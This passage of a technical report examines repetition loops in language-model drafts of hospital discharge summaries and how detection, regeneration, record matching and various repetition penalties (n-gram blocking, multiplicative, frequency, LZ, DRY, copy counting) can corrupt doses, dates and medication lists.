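2. **Discard the text back to the start of the first copy.** Deleting only the later copies would leave "Please have your INR checked on" without a date, and the model would continue from the point where it had already gone wrong. Deleting a fixed number of tokens, as Ettifouri and colleagues do, is also risky. A cut of 20 tokens would remove only about three of the six INR copies, and with three copies still in place some models have a high chance of continuing the loop. The software also has to clear the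 model's stored information about the deleted text.

3. **Regenerate the section with something changed.** Under greedy decoding, the same model with the same text will normally write the same loop again. The software could draw tokens at random, use another model, apply a repetition penalty or add the missing fact to the prompt. It is safer to restart the whole section than the last sentence, because the text may have begun to circle before the exact copies appeared.

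4. **Check that the required sections exist.** Each should appear once and contain text, and the draft should end with the end-of-text token instead of at the output limit.

5. **Refer the draft to a clinician** if the second or third attempt also loops or a section is still missing. The clinician should see which section the software rewrote and why, because the new version may look as if nothing had happened.

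The best evidence for regenerating comes from Xie and colleagues. They cut off the repetitive part of each answer and then gave the model a short prompt and a limited number of tokens to finish. These are the shares of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 0.6:

| Questions | Original | After cutting | After regenerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.8% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
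| Harder mathematics | 90.8% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| 2025 mathematics contest | 37.9% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 43.4% | 42.9% | 43.4% |

Cutting alone caused a loss of up to 11.5 percentage points, and regenerating recovered nearly all of it. Some answers looped again after the second attempt, so the software needs a maximum number of attempts.

Stopping the model too early can also remove new material. At a temperature of 0, more than 80% of the paragraphs after the cutting point were repeats on every set of questions. At 0.6, only 14% were repeats in the contest answers, so the cut often removed new material. A hospital that samples at higher temperatures may prefer to wait for one or two more copies before it stops the model.

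Ettifouri and colleagues also had the model go back and try again, but their results are less clear. With their method, the compressed model's correct answers rose from 63 to 69 out of 100, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the model used 28% more tokens. After repeated alarms, their software inserts an instruction to recheck the previous step. In a clinical note, the software would have to remove that instruction before anyone signed the draft.

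Yue and colleagues tested a simple version of the section check, which compares the headings in a draft with those in the physician's summary. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, their models scored between 0.15 and 0.29. The 128-token limit left little room for more than one or two sections, so these scores don't show how well a full-length draft would do. Checking headings alone is also too weak a test, because the heading "Discharge medications" could be followed by nothing or by looping text. The software should also compare the drugs in that section with the discharge prescriptions.

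None of the studies described here tested the whole sequence on clinical notes. A hospital that adopts it should record every alarm, including those that a second attempt resolved. Otherwise nobody will notice if a model update makes loops more common, because the finished notes will look free of them.

### Matching procedures and dates to the record

Scattered repetition needs a different check, because the danger is that details change from one mention to the next. In the earlier example, a draft gave two dates for one cardioversion. Software could look for such conflicts by extracting each procedure and its date from the draft and checking them against the hospital's procedure records.

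To check a draft note's mentions of a procedure against the patient's record, software would first have to convert "hospital day 3" into a calendar date and recognize that "cardioversion" and "electrical shock to restore rhythm" mean the same thing. If the record shows one cardioversion, on day 3, the software can flag the sentence in the draft that says day 5. If the record shows one on each day, both sentences can stay. If it shows none, a clinician has to decide, since the procedure may have taken place at another hospital or nobody may have entered it yet.

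The same method could compare the drugs and doses in the draft with the discharge prescriptions. But two doses of one drug aren't always a conflict, because a good summary may give both the dose the patient took at home and the new one. The software would need to identify which dose each sentence describes.

No study described here tested the matching of procedures and dates. Yue and colleagues came closest, with a check for contradictions. They used two language models trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, and flagged a draft only if both gave a contradiction a probability above 0.7. The check flagged 7.0% to 9.4% of drafts, depending on the model and decoding rule. No clinician reviewed the results, so the check's error rate is unknown.

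This check would probably miss the second cardioversion. It compared each draft only with information from admission, such as the patient's history and first examination, which can't contradict a statement about day 5. Comparing the two sentences with each other may not help either, because a patient can have the procedure twice.

Matching could also produce many false alarms, since Dua and colleagues found that so few of the facts in physicians' summaries appeared in the earlier notes. Procedures should be easier to find there than decisions made on the day of discharge, but sending every unmatched statement to a clinician would create a lot of work. Starting with procedures that appear in a draft under more than one date would be better.

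Researchers could test this with a few hundred real summaries that mention a procedure once. They would add a second mention to each, with the correct date in half and a wrong date in the rest. They should also include patients who really had the same procedure more than once, such as dialysis. The results would show how many wrong dates the software catches and how often it flags a correct one. Giving the same summaries to clinicians without the software would show whether it finds errors they miss.

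## Repetition penalties and their cost to dates, doses and lists

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text before the software picks the next token, whereas a loop detector reacts after a draft has begun to repeat itself. Operators can switch on most penalties without retraining the model, but they can also suppress wording that should repeat.

The examples below use the medication list of the woman with pneumonia and an irregular heartbeat. It lists apixaban 5 mg and metoprolol 25 mg, both "PO BID" (by mouth, twice a day), followed by lisinopril 10 mg and atorvastatin 40 mg, both "PO DAILY". For simplicity, each word counts as one token unless stated otherwise, and the scores are invented.

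### Blocking repeated three-word runs

The strictest method is n-gram blocking, which forbids any run of n tokens from appearing twice. With n set to 3, before generating each token, the software searches the earlier text for the last two tokens and gives any token that followed them there a probability of zero.

In the woman's list, "BID" follows "mg PO" in the apixaban line. When the model reaches "Metoprolol 25 mg PO", it can't write "BID" again, even if it gave that token a probability of 99.9%. It might write "twice a day", which would be harmless, or "DAILY", which would halve her daily dose. If it writes "DAILY", the lisinopril line can't use either term after "mg PO" and needs a third schedule or a new wording, so the model has fewer correct options as the list gets longer.

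Drug names can have this problem too. If "apixaban" takes four tokens, the model can't write the first three in sequence a second time, so it could spell the name correctly only once per note. After that, it would have to misspell the name or switch to the brand name. If the software also counts the patient's existing notes as earlier text, the model couldn't copy the name from them at all.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler version that blocks repeated runs of four tokens. On Llama-3-70B, it reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 92.1% to 81.2% and on a broad knowledge test from 79.2% to 71.4%. Blocking repeated four-word runs would allow a second "mg PO DAILY" but not a second "10 mg PO DAILY", so a note still could not list two drugs with the same dose and schedule in this format.

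### A multiplicative penalty of 1.2

Most software for running open models offers a softer rule, which changes the score z of every token that has already appeared:

z′ = z/θ if z is zero or positive, and z′ = z × θ if z is negative

The operator sets θ, usually between 1.1 and 1.3. The rule has two parts because dividing a negative score by θ would move it closer to zero and make the token more probable.

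Suppose every drug listed so far is taken once a day, and so is the next one. "DAILY" has a score of 5.0, and "BID", which hasn't appeared yet, has 4.2. No other token is plausible. The table shows how a penalty of 1.2 changes these scores, and how it changes them if both scores start 6 points lower.

| | "DAILY" | "BID" | Probability of "DAILY" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5.0 | 4.2 | 69% |
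| After the penalty | 4.17 | 4.2 | 49% |
| Original scores minus 6 | −1.0 | −1.8 | 69% |
| After the penalty | −1.2 | −1.8 | 65% |

Greedy decoding would write the wrong schedule in the first case and the right one in the second, although the model's original probabilities were the same in both cases. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so training does not determine where the scores lie relative to zero, but the penalty's effect depends on it.

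Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that the share of already used tokens with positive scores ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the same penalty setting affects models differently. Hollows then ran each of five models twice with a penalty of 1.3, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs differed in 58% to 96% of their tokens, although they were identical when the penalty was turned off. Most of these differences followed from a single early change in the text, so the percentages don't measure how many token choices the penalty changed independently.

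A repetition penalty θ pushes a repeated token's positive top score z below the score of an unseen token whenever the lead between them is smaller than z(1 − 1/θ). In the example, the lead is 0.8 and the limit is 0.83. The limit grows with the top score, which was typically 24.8 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At that score, a penalty of 1.2 can overturn a lead of 4.1, so "BID" could replace a "DAILY" to which the model gave about 60 times the probability.

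Hollows also tested the penalty on JSON, a data format that repeats the same brackets, commas and quotation marks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced valid output for 97% of 200 real formats without a penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1 and only 23% with a penalty of 1.3. A medication list also depends on repeated tokens, but its errors would be harder to find. A program can detect a missing bracket, but a line such as "Metoprolol 25 mg PO DAILY" is well formed even if the dose or frequency is wrong.

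A mild penalty can do more good than harm when loops are common. Chen and Wang applied a penalty of 1.1 to structured answers from Qwen3-4B, and the number that looped to the output limit fell from 59 to 22 out of 360. The share of valid JSON rose from 27% to 51%, probably in part because fewer answers ended in a loop. But in Hollows's tests, the same setting lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate on programming problems from 59% to 47%. A hospital may be using this penalty without having chosen it, because Ollama, a program for running models locally, sets it to 1.1 by default.

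Hollows tried applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities, which removes the dependence on zero. This raises a used token's probability p to the power θ before rescaling. In the example, "DAILY" falls from 0.69 to 0.64, still well above "BID" at 0.31. The rate of valid JSON returned to 97% at a setting of 1.3. However, this version also penalizes loops only lightly. If the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01, greedy decoding leaves the loop only when θ exceeds 458.

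### Presence and frequency penalties

Many commercial services offer two penalties that subtract from a token's score:

presence: z′ = z − β, if the token has appeared at all

frequency: z′ = z − α × c, where c is how often it has appeared

Both depend only on the gap between scores, so moving every score up or down by the same amount makes no difference. Hollows confirmed this for the presence penalty, which gave identical text in both runs on every model.

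A presence penalty of 0.5 would leave "DAILY" at 4.5, still ahead of "BID" at 4.2, while a penalty of 1 would lower it to 4.0, behind "BID." Because the penalty doesn't grow with each repetition, it has a limited effect on loops. According to Chen and Wang, a presence penalty of 1 raises the probability at which top-p 0.9 locks a token only from 0.9 to 0.961. On ten of their eleven models, at least 77% of the repeated spans stayed locked.

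The frequency penalty grows each time a token is repeated, so it eventually breaks a loop but also puts long lists at risk. With α at 0.1, nine earlier uses of "DAILY" lower its score by 0.9 points. A patient with three once-daily drugs would get a correct list, but a patient with ten might get "BID" on the last line. If the summary also lists the medicines the patient took before admission, those lines count too, and the error could come sooner.

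Dates have the same problem. A summary may mention the current year twenty times, and each mention lowers the year's score further. The model could eventually date a scan to the previous year, or write "hospital day 4" for a procedure it had correctly placed on day 3.

In Chen and Wang's structured tests, a frequency penalty of 0.1 cut the number of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that looped to the limit from 54 to 7. But the number that looped at some point rose from 58 to 85, and the share of requested items in the answers fell from 66% to 43%. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that in long texts, under a penalty of 0.3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B can repeat one token until the penalty becomes too large, then move on to another and repeat that. They attribute this to the penalty building up on common tokens until the model can't use them even where it needs them.

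### Penalties in radiology report generators

Before large language models became common, developers were already building repetition penalties into software that describes chest X-rays. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2020) used a softer form of three-word blocking in *Reinforced Medical Report Generation with X-Linear Attention and Repetition Penalty*. For each earlier copy of a three-word run, their software subtracted 2 from the log-probability of the word that would complete the run again, which divided that word's probability by about 7.4.

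During training, the model's randomly drawn reports were compared with its greedy ones, and the researchers applied the penalty to the greedy ones. On two public collections of X-ray reports, one version of the overlap score BLEU rose from 0.131 to 0.140 on the first and from 0.154 to 0.157 on the second. CIDEr, an overlap score that gives more weight to distinctive phrases, fell slightly on both. The researchers say the reports became more readable, but they didn't count repetitions or measure whether the findings were correct.

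Radiologists repeat the same wording when they rule things out, so this penalty could make a report incorrect. Suppose a report says "There is no pleural effusion" and the model has begun the next sentence with "There is". If "no" has a probability of 0.85 and "a" has 0.15, the penalty would reduce "no" to 0.11, and greedy decoding would write "There is a". The sentence could then report a collapsed lung that the patient doesn't have. A discharge summary contains many such negatives, so a penalty this large would be dangerous if it applied while the model wrote real notes.

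In *Hybrid Reinforced Medical Report Generation with M-Linear Attention and Repetition Penalty*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed penalty with an adaptive one that grows exponentially. They blame much of the repetition on the many sentences about normal findings in the training reports. Radiologists have good reason to repeat "no" in those sentences.

### The LZ penalty

The LZ penalty, which Ginart and colleagues named after the compression researchers Lempel and Ziv, targets repeated phrases instead of repeated words. It adds a multiple of each token's storage cost in a compressed file, which is low if the token continues an earlier phrase:

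z′ = z + αΔ

The cost Δ, in bits, takes one of three values:

| The token | Δ |
|---|---|
| does not appear in the stretch of text that the method searches | log₂ V |
| appears there, δ tokens back, but would not extend a repeated run | log₂ δ |
| would extend a run of l tokens that occurred d tokens back | log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(ld)) − 1 |

V is the size of the vocabulary. When V is 128,000 and the search covers 512 tokens, Δ ranges from about −1 for a token that continues a long repeat to about 17 for a new one. Ginart and colleagues set α to 0.15.

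On a medication list, the effect depends on which schedules already appear. If "BID" is new, it gains about 2.6 points relative to a "DAILY" that would complete a second "mg PO DAILY". "BID" could then score higher even if the model gave "DAILY" 13 times the probability. If "BID" appeared 20 tokens earlier, it gains at most 0.8 points. The method therefore favors schedules that the list hasn't used yet, which would usually be the less common ones.

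Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on two reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using difficult science and mathematics questions and answers of up to 24,000 tokens. Almost no answers looped, even under greedy decoding, and accuracy didn't suffer. With the best multiplicative penalty, up to about 4% of answers looped at low temperatures. The LZ penalty can change the difference between two tokens' scores by only about 2.7 points, so it probably works by discouraging the first few copies. Once a model is deep in a loop, the score of the next repeated token may exceed the alternatives by much more than that.

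The researchers expect worse results when a user wants repetition, as in a request to write the letter "a" 100 times. A column of identical schedules is a more realistic case, but they didn't test one.

### DRY and the length of the match

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a run that has already appeared word for word. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann devised it, and several programs for running local models include it. If the last n tokens match an earlier passage, the token that followed that passage loses

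0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻²

points, provided n is at least 2. These are common default settings. The next table gives the penalty for different match lengths. Its last column shows how many times as probable as an unpenalized rival the repeated token must be to survive greedy decoding.

| Tokens already matching | Penalty | Required advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.1 times |
| 4 | 2.45 | 12 times |
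| 5 | 4.29 | 73 times |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1,800 times |

After "Atorvastatin 40 mg PO", two tokens match the lisinopril line, so "DAILY" loses only 0.8 points. The penalty is larger for longer repeated instructions. In a list where every line ends in "take one tablet by mouth daily", five tokens match before "daily", so "daily" needs to be 73 times as probable as "nightly" or "twice" to offset the penalty.

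DRY could also turn a harmless duplicate into a contradiction. Suppose the hospital course says that the woman "underwent cardioversion on hospital day 3", and the model starts to write the same words a page later. The penalty grows with each matching word. The model may still write "hospital" and "day" because little else fits after "on", but many numbers fit after "day". By then five tokens match, and "3" loses 4.29 points. The model might write "5" instead, and the note would then seem to record a second cardioversion.

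In general text, DRY performed well against the older penalties. Weidmann and colleagues generated 16,566 texts with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and counted how often a token extended a repeated run of at least four tokens. The rate was 12.4% without a penalty, 8.3% with the multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY. Human raters compared DRY with a multiplicative penalty of 1.15. They preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of cases and the multiplicative penalty's in 8%. Some said the multiplicative penalty had broken bulleted lists.

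### Why short lines escape DRY

DRY protects formatting by stopping each match at a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and by never penalizing those characters. In one test of tables and dialogues, DRY penalized a token that the format needed at 28.4% of steps without these safeguards and at 1.2% with them.

But the breaks also limit the penalty on loops made of short lines. If a model keeps writing "Potassium: 4.1" on a new line, the match restarts after every colon and line break, however many copies there are. If at most six tokens lie between two breaks, the match is never longer than five tokens when the model picks the next one, so the penalty never exceeds 4.29. Under top-p 0.9, the loop can't end if the model gives every token in it a probability of at least 0.9985 before the penalty.

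Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. Of the spans that locked without DRY, 61% stayed locked with DRY when there were six tokens between colons, and 0.2% when there were eight. When they used semicolons, which don't stop a match, DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans. When models wrote freely, all 199 loops that occurred with DRY on, across six models, had at most seven tokens between breaks.

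In a discharge summary, DRY might stop a sentence from repeating in the hospital course but still allow a potassium result to repeat through the rest of the draft.

### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang's remedy is to count how often a continuation has occurred. Before each token, the software looks for earlier places where the same 24 tokens came before it, this time ignoring breaks. If c of those places continued with the same token, and c is at least 2, the token loses

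0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻²

points. The penalty is 0.8 for two earlier occurrences, 2.4 for three, 7.2 for four and 21.6 for five. It soon outweighs the model's preference for the loop, whatever the line looks like.

They tested the count on 1,800 structured answers from five models. DRY alone left 167 answers with loops, 150 of which ran to the output limit. Adding the count reduced the answers with loops to 34, none of which reached the limit. Using the count without DRY's own penalty left 92 answers with loops, one of which reached the limit.

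The count alone has a clear advantage for medication lists. Lines for different drugs rarely share 24 tokens in a row, so it would leave an ordinary column of "PO DAILY" entries untouched. It also would not penalize a second mention of the cardioversion date, because the penalty needs at least two earlier occurrences.

However, the penalty starts late. If "Please have your INR checked on" takes six tokens, the penalty doesn't begin until the seventh copy, and every copy in Yue and colleagues' printed example could have appeared before then. The penalty would keep such a loop from filling the draft, but software would still have to detect the copies and regenerate the section.

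### What DRY costs in accuracy and copying

Mathematical reasoning reuses expressions, much as a medication list reuses schedules. Chen and Wang measured how accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems changed, in percentage points, compared with each model's usual settings:

| Model and problems | DRY | Count alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder mathematics | −14.2 | +0.2 |
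| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder mathematics | −11.4 | −1.0 |

In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave its final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2). A single changed symbol in otherwise correct text is the kind of error that would matter most in a dose.

Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss. Llama-3-70B solved 92.0% of the school mathematics problems with DRY and 92.1% without it. Their model was much larger, they didn't use the harder problems, and they limited the search for matches to 1,024 tokens. Chen and Wang tried the same limit on the harder problems, and Qwen3-4B still lost 9.2 points. DRY may therefore harm a large model's accuracy less, but a hospital that runs a small model shouldn't rely on the result for Llama-3-70B.

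Performance dropped more on copying tasks. When Chen and Wang asked the models to repeat a given sentence, paragraph or line several times, switching on DRY cut the success rate from 95% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 12% for Qwen3-4B. On a stricter set of 160 attempts per model, the count alone recovered about half of the loss.

Another test was closer to writing a medication list. The models had to produce tables and other records whose contents were fully determined by the prompt. A record counted as correct only if every field was right. DRY reduced Qwen3-4B's score from 31.3 to 18.6 out of 100 and Llama's from 31.5 to 24.8. Loops were rare in these tasks, so the scores mainly reflect wrong or missing content. With the count alone, Qwen3-4B scored 26.5 and Llama scored 26.8, though Llama's improvement over DRY could be due to chance.

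Ten tasks required the same note of more than 25 tokens in every record. With DRY, both models scored zero on all of them and added extra spaces to later copies, which broke the match. The count alone scored little better, at 5.5 and 3.6, because notes this long trigger it from the third copy onward. A hospital that prints the same long warning beside several drugs could have this problem with either method.

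### Using more randomness instead

A hospital could leave penalties off and raise the temperature or top-p, which gives the model more chances to leave a loop. In the BioMamba study, repetition fell by roughly half when top-p rose from 0.9 to 0.95. But the added randomness can also lead the model to write a wrong fact.

Top-p sampling protects a dosing schedule only when the model is nearly sure of it. If the correct schedule, "DAILY", has a probability of 0.90 and "BID" has the rest, a top-p of 0.95 keeps both, and the model writes the wrong schedule one time in ten. In a list of 12 such lines, the chance of at least one error would be 72%, while greedy decoding would get all 12 right.

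Yue and colleagues provide the only clinical figures on this trade-off in the studies described here. The table breaks down the results of their contradiction check by decoding method, with 500 drafts from models with 2.7 billion parameters behind each rate:

| Decoding | Mamba2, fine-tuned | BioMamba, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 9.4% | 7.0% |

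The Mamba2 rates rise with randomness, but the increase from 7.0% to 9.4% is only 12 drafts, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (5.1% to 9.6% and 7.1% to 12.3%). BioMamba's rates don't rise. Randomness may still cause errors that this check couldn't detect, since the notes from admission can't reveal a wrong dose in the discharge prescriptions.

### Settings for narrative, lists and copied fields

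These methods affect different parts of a note differently, so software that generates a discharge summary section by section could use different settings for each.

The main risk in the hospital course is a changed date, so counting copies seems the best choice. It doesn't penalize a second mention, but it stops a loop before it can fill the draft. Few hospitals will have it, because Chen and Wang built it as a modification of llama.cpp. A hospital that has only DRY could raise the match length at which the penalty starts from 2 to perhaps 12. That would keep the penalty from changing the cardioversion date, but the penalty would miss even more loops made of short lines. Any dates in the draft would still need checking against the record.

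Medication and laboratory lists should have no penalty on individual words and no blocking of short runs. For a medication list too, the count alone is the better option. Chen and Wang recommend combining it with DRY for itemized text, because the combination yields more of the different items that a prompt requests. But once the model has listed all the patient's drugs, any new item would be a drug the patient doesn't take.

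Fields that must match the record exactly, such as allergies, doses and standard warnings, are safer without a repetition penalty, and safer still if the model doesn't generate them. If the discharge prescriptions are already in the hospital's system, ordinary software can insert them into the summary, so neither a loop nor a penalty can alter them.

Apart from the radiology systems and the BioMamba check, the experiments behind these recommendations used general text, code, mathematics and made-up records. A hospital could test the recommendations on its own data by having its model copy several hundred real prescription lists under each penalty setting. Staff would count every changed drug, dose and schedule, then run the same settings on drafts that had looped. A setting that ends the loops but changes one dose in a hundred would probably be worse than no penalty, because a clinician is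 more likely to notice a loop than a changed dose.
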